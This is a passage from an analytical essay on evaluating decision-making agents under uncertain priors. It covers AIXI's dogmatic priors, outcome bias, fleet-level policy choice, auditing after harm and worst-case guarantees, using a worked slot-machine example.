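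When θ has a continuous range, two priors can look almost identical and still lead to different behaviour. In one of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the agent has to estimate a quantity that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, a sensor reports the exact value; otherwise it reports a random number. The agent's prior divides the range into thin strips, wrongly excludes every second one, and spreads the probability evenly over the rest. As the strips get thinner, this prior assigns nearly the correct probability to any fixed interval, but the agent's average squared error approaches a level about 19% above the best possible. The excess error persists because the agent dismisses every reading in an excluded strip as noise and trusts the other readings too much.

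This matters for priors estimated from samples, which in general are guaranteed to converge to the correct prior only weakly. Kara and Yüksel show that weak convergence is enough if costs and actions meet some further conditions and the distribution of the sensor's readings changes smoothly with the true value, as it does when the sensor adds normally distributed noise.

### Optimal behaviour under a bad prior

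A bound of this kind is reassuring only if the agent's prior is close to the correct one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly an optimal agent can behave otherwise. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a prior that gives some probability to every computable environment. Environments with shorter programs get more weight, so the prior depends on the computer used to measure program length.

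Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* can be built around any computable policy, however poor. It puts most of the probability on an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from this policy, then never gives a reward again. As long as the agent follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal environment, so no evidence lowers the probability of punishment. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible total is 1, and the punishing environment has a probability of 99%. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.01. An agent that expects 0.02 from following the policy will keep to it, even if another policy would earn almost 1. When AIXI has to predict binary digits, such a prior can make it right only a third of the time, while guessing at random would be right half the time.

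Under its own prior, this agent is optimal by both the ex-ante and the posterior standard. It also learns to predict the results of its own actions accurately, so an auditor comparing its forecasts with its results would eventually find nothing wrong. But under someone else's prior, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any AIXI agent, however sensible, scores close to zero under some prior for which other policies score close to 1. One such prior puts most of the probability on an environment that punishes the agent's first action.

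Other priors cause different failures. With an *indifference prior*, an agent with a finite lifetime rates all policies equally good, so anything it does meets both standards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents a computable variant of AIXI from acting at all.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter suggest treating the computers that define them as unnatural, though they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. But a milder version could easily occur in practice. A designer who fears that untested actions could be disastrous may give the agent a prior that makes them all look disastrous. The agent will then never try them, so it will never find out whether the fear was justified. This may be what the designer wants for a system that can cause irreversible harm, but the agent's optimality is no evidence that the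 fear was reasonable.

One could try to avoid the problem by dropping the prior and requiring only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This requirement eliminates two of the six policies in the machine problem, but it eliminates none when the environments include all computable ones. The reason is a result proved by Leike and Hutter that for any two different policies, some environment gives one a high reward and the other a low reward.

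Another option is to ignore early losses and require only that the agent's average shortfall shrink to zero over time. AIXI doesn't meet this requirement in every computable environment. Adding exploration can help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as an example. But an agent can satisfy the requirement by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference. Meeting it in every environment also takes experiments that the agent expects to cause large losses or be very dangerous, which makes it a poor standard for a deployed agent.

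### Judging by results

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker could have known. In the machine problem, the fully adaptive policy earns more than the safe 1.10 in only 34% of runs. Someone judging by a single run would therefore usually conclude that the agent should have played safe. Even when the machine is good, the policy earns less than 1.10 in 36% of runs. It would take results from about 7,600 independent machines for the policy's average advantage of 0.015 to reach two standard errors.

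Luck can also make a bad decision look good. An agent that plays again after a loss has a 32% chance of winning and finishing with 1 instead of 0.55. Given what it knew, though, the second play was worth only 0.32, less than the safe option's 0.55.

Results are still evidence about whether the agent's prior was right. Suppose the designer assumed that half of all machines were good, and the first play pays out on only 30 of 100 independent machines, when the designer would have expected about 50, give or take 5. These results suggest that only about one machine in six is good, in which case the fully adaptive policy is worth about 0.83, far less than playing safe. The designer should now change the prior, even though all hundred decisions were reasonable under it.

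Sometimes the agent reaches a history that the designer or evaluator thought impossible. Suppose the designer assumed that a machine pays either every time or never, and the agent has three rounds. A win followed by a loss then has prior probability zero, so the designer's best plan may prescribe anything for the third round after that history. If machines actually pay 80% or 20% of the time, an agent that plays the first two rounds will reach this history in 16% of runs.

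The designer's posterior is undefined at that point, so an evaluator with the same prior can't say which action would have been best. Anyone who chooses a new prior after something has gone wrong can pick one that supports the verdict they want. Reserving some probability in advance for values of θ outside the main model is safer. If the designer had spread 1% of the prior evenly over machines with payout rates between 0 and 1, all the probability would shift to those machines after a win and a loss. The chance of another win would then be 0.5, and the agent should play safe.

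Savage similarly argued that if one extreme reading makes experts doubt that errors follow a Normal distribution, they presumably had some doubt all along that their stated model left out.

### Choosing a design for a fleet

Suppose a company has to choose one policy for 1,000 machines before any of them has a history. The prior average is then the natural standard. If each machine's θ is an independent draw, the fully adaptive policy earns a total of about 1,115, with a standard deviation of 21. It beats the 1,100 from playing safe about three times in four.

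The case for averaging is weaker if all the machines come from the same batch and share one θ. The expected total is still 1,115, but the company will earn either about 1,550 or about 680. A company that couldn't survive earning 680 should maximise average utility instead of average reward.

A shared θ also makes it wasteful for every agent to experiment alone. If ten agents tried their machines in the first round and all 1,000 used the results in the second, the expected total would rise to about 1,219. An evaluator who scored each agent separately would miss this gain from sharing results.

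The main objection to the prior average is that it doesn't show who bears the losses. Half of the independent machines are bad, and their owners can expect 0.68 each when they could have had 1.10. The owners of good machines get the gains. This doesn't matter if one company owns all the machines, but separate owners may reasonably object.

### Approving an action now

Whoever approves the agent's next action already knows part of the history and can't change it. Savage held that the right choice maximises expected income under the probabilities that apply at the moment of decision, which is the posterior standard. A source's past reliability can be a poor guide to that choice. Berger and Wolpert describe an instrument that returns the exact value of θ 1% of the time and otherwise returns nothing. One should believe any value it returns, even though the instrument is almost useless on average.

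The approver also has to predict what the agent will do next. Playing the machine is the better first action only if the agent then makes good use of the result. If the agent would play again whatever happened, the expected total after approving the first play is only 1.00. A calculation that is correct for an ideal agent can therefore be wrong for the deployed agent.

Approving actions one at a time also has drawbacks. Each approval can look reasonable while the total harm exceeds an average cap, and the posterior leaves out the effects a policy has when others can predict it. Where either problem matters, the approver has to consider the whole policy.

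### Auditing after harm

To judge whether an agent decided well, an auditor should look at what it knew before each action. Suppose an agent tries the machine, loses and then plays safe. It earns 0.55, whereas playing safe from the start would have earned 1.10. Both decisions were still right if the prior of 0.5 was reasonable. On a bad machine, the policy's expected regret, which measures the loss from not knowing θ, is 0.42. Playing safe from the start would have avoided that regret but given up 0.45 on a good machine.

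If the auditor used the agent's own prior, even an agent with a dogmatic prior would pass every audit. A fairer test is whether a careful designer could have defended the prior with the evidence available at the time. When people disagree about this, the auditor can report the likelihoods and let others apply their own priors. Here, a loss has probability 0.2 with a good machine and 0.8 with a bad one. Berger and Wolpert recommend reporting the full likelihood for the same reason.

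If the auditor also runs new tests, the dispute over the likelihood affects the results. Suppose an agent fails 6 tests out of 100. For Savage, this is the same evidence whether the auditor planned to run 100 tests or to stop at the sixth failure. A frequentist who wants an unbiased estimate of the failure rate gets 6% under the first plan and about 5.1% under the second. Frequentists also object that a tester who is free to stop at any time can eventually obtain a statistically significant result against a true hypothesis. Savage responded that statistical significance is a poor measure of the strength of evidence.

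Realised outcomes matter for compensation because a user can suffer a real loss from a reasonable decision. Calculating that loss doesn't require a prior, and outcomes are harder to dispute than claims about what an agent believed. But if designers had to pay whenever their agent earned less than the safe option, they would have to pay in 66% of runs of the fully adaptive policy, and they would probably build agents that never experiment.

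### Guaranteeing a result to every user

A user with a bad machine gains nothing from the good machines that other people own. If a company promises every user a minimum expected reward, it has to judge policies by the worst case over θ. Playing safe is then best, and the promise of 1.10 holds under any prior.

A guarantee at every θ still doesn't cover every history. Berger and Wolpert show this for confidence sets, ranges that should contain the true θ. If a method's range contains θ at least 95% of the time whatever θ is, then under any prior the posterior probability that it contains θ averages at least 95% over the possible observations, but it can be much lower after some of them.

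Worst-case reward also depends heavily on which values of θ are considered possible. If the agent gets no reward under one of those values whatever it does, every policy has a worst case of zero, and worst-case reward can't be used to rank them. Che and colleagues prefer worst-case regret for a similar reason. An agent that planned for the worst reward would assume that its data were worthless and ignore them, but ignoring informative data leads to high regret. Their agent is still cautious, which slows its learning. With n signals from an informative source, its error shrinks roughly as e^{−C√n} for some constant C, whereas the error of an observer who knows the signals' quality shrinks exponentially in n.

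Regret has a different weakness. It can change when someone adds an option that the agent has no good reason to use. Suppose a third option in round two pays 2 if the machine is good and loses 1,000 if it is bad. The oracle would take this option when the machine is good, so every original policy's regret in that case rises by 1.2. Among policies that don't use the new option, playing the machine both times now has the lowest worst-case regret, although its average reward is still only 1.00.

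A company can also guarantee less than the maximum and choose the rule with the highest average reward that still meets the guarantee. If it guarantees an expected reward of at least 1.00 on every machine, the best rule follows the fully adaptive policy 24% of the time and otherwise plays safe, which gives an average reward of about 1.104. Compared with the fully adaptive policy, the expected reward rises from 0.68 to 1.00 on a bad machine and falls from 1.55 to 1.21 on a good one.
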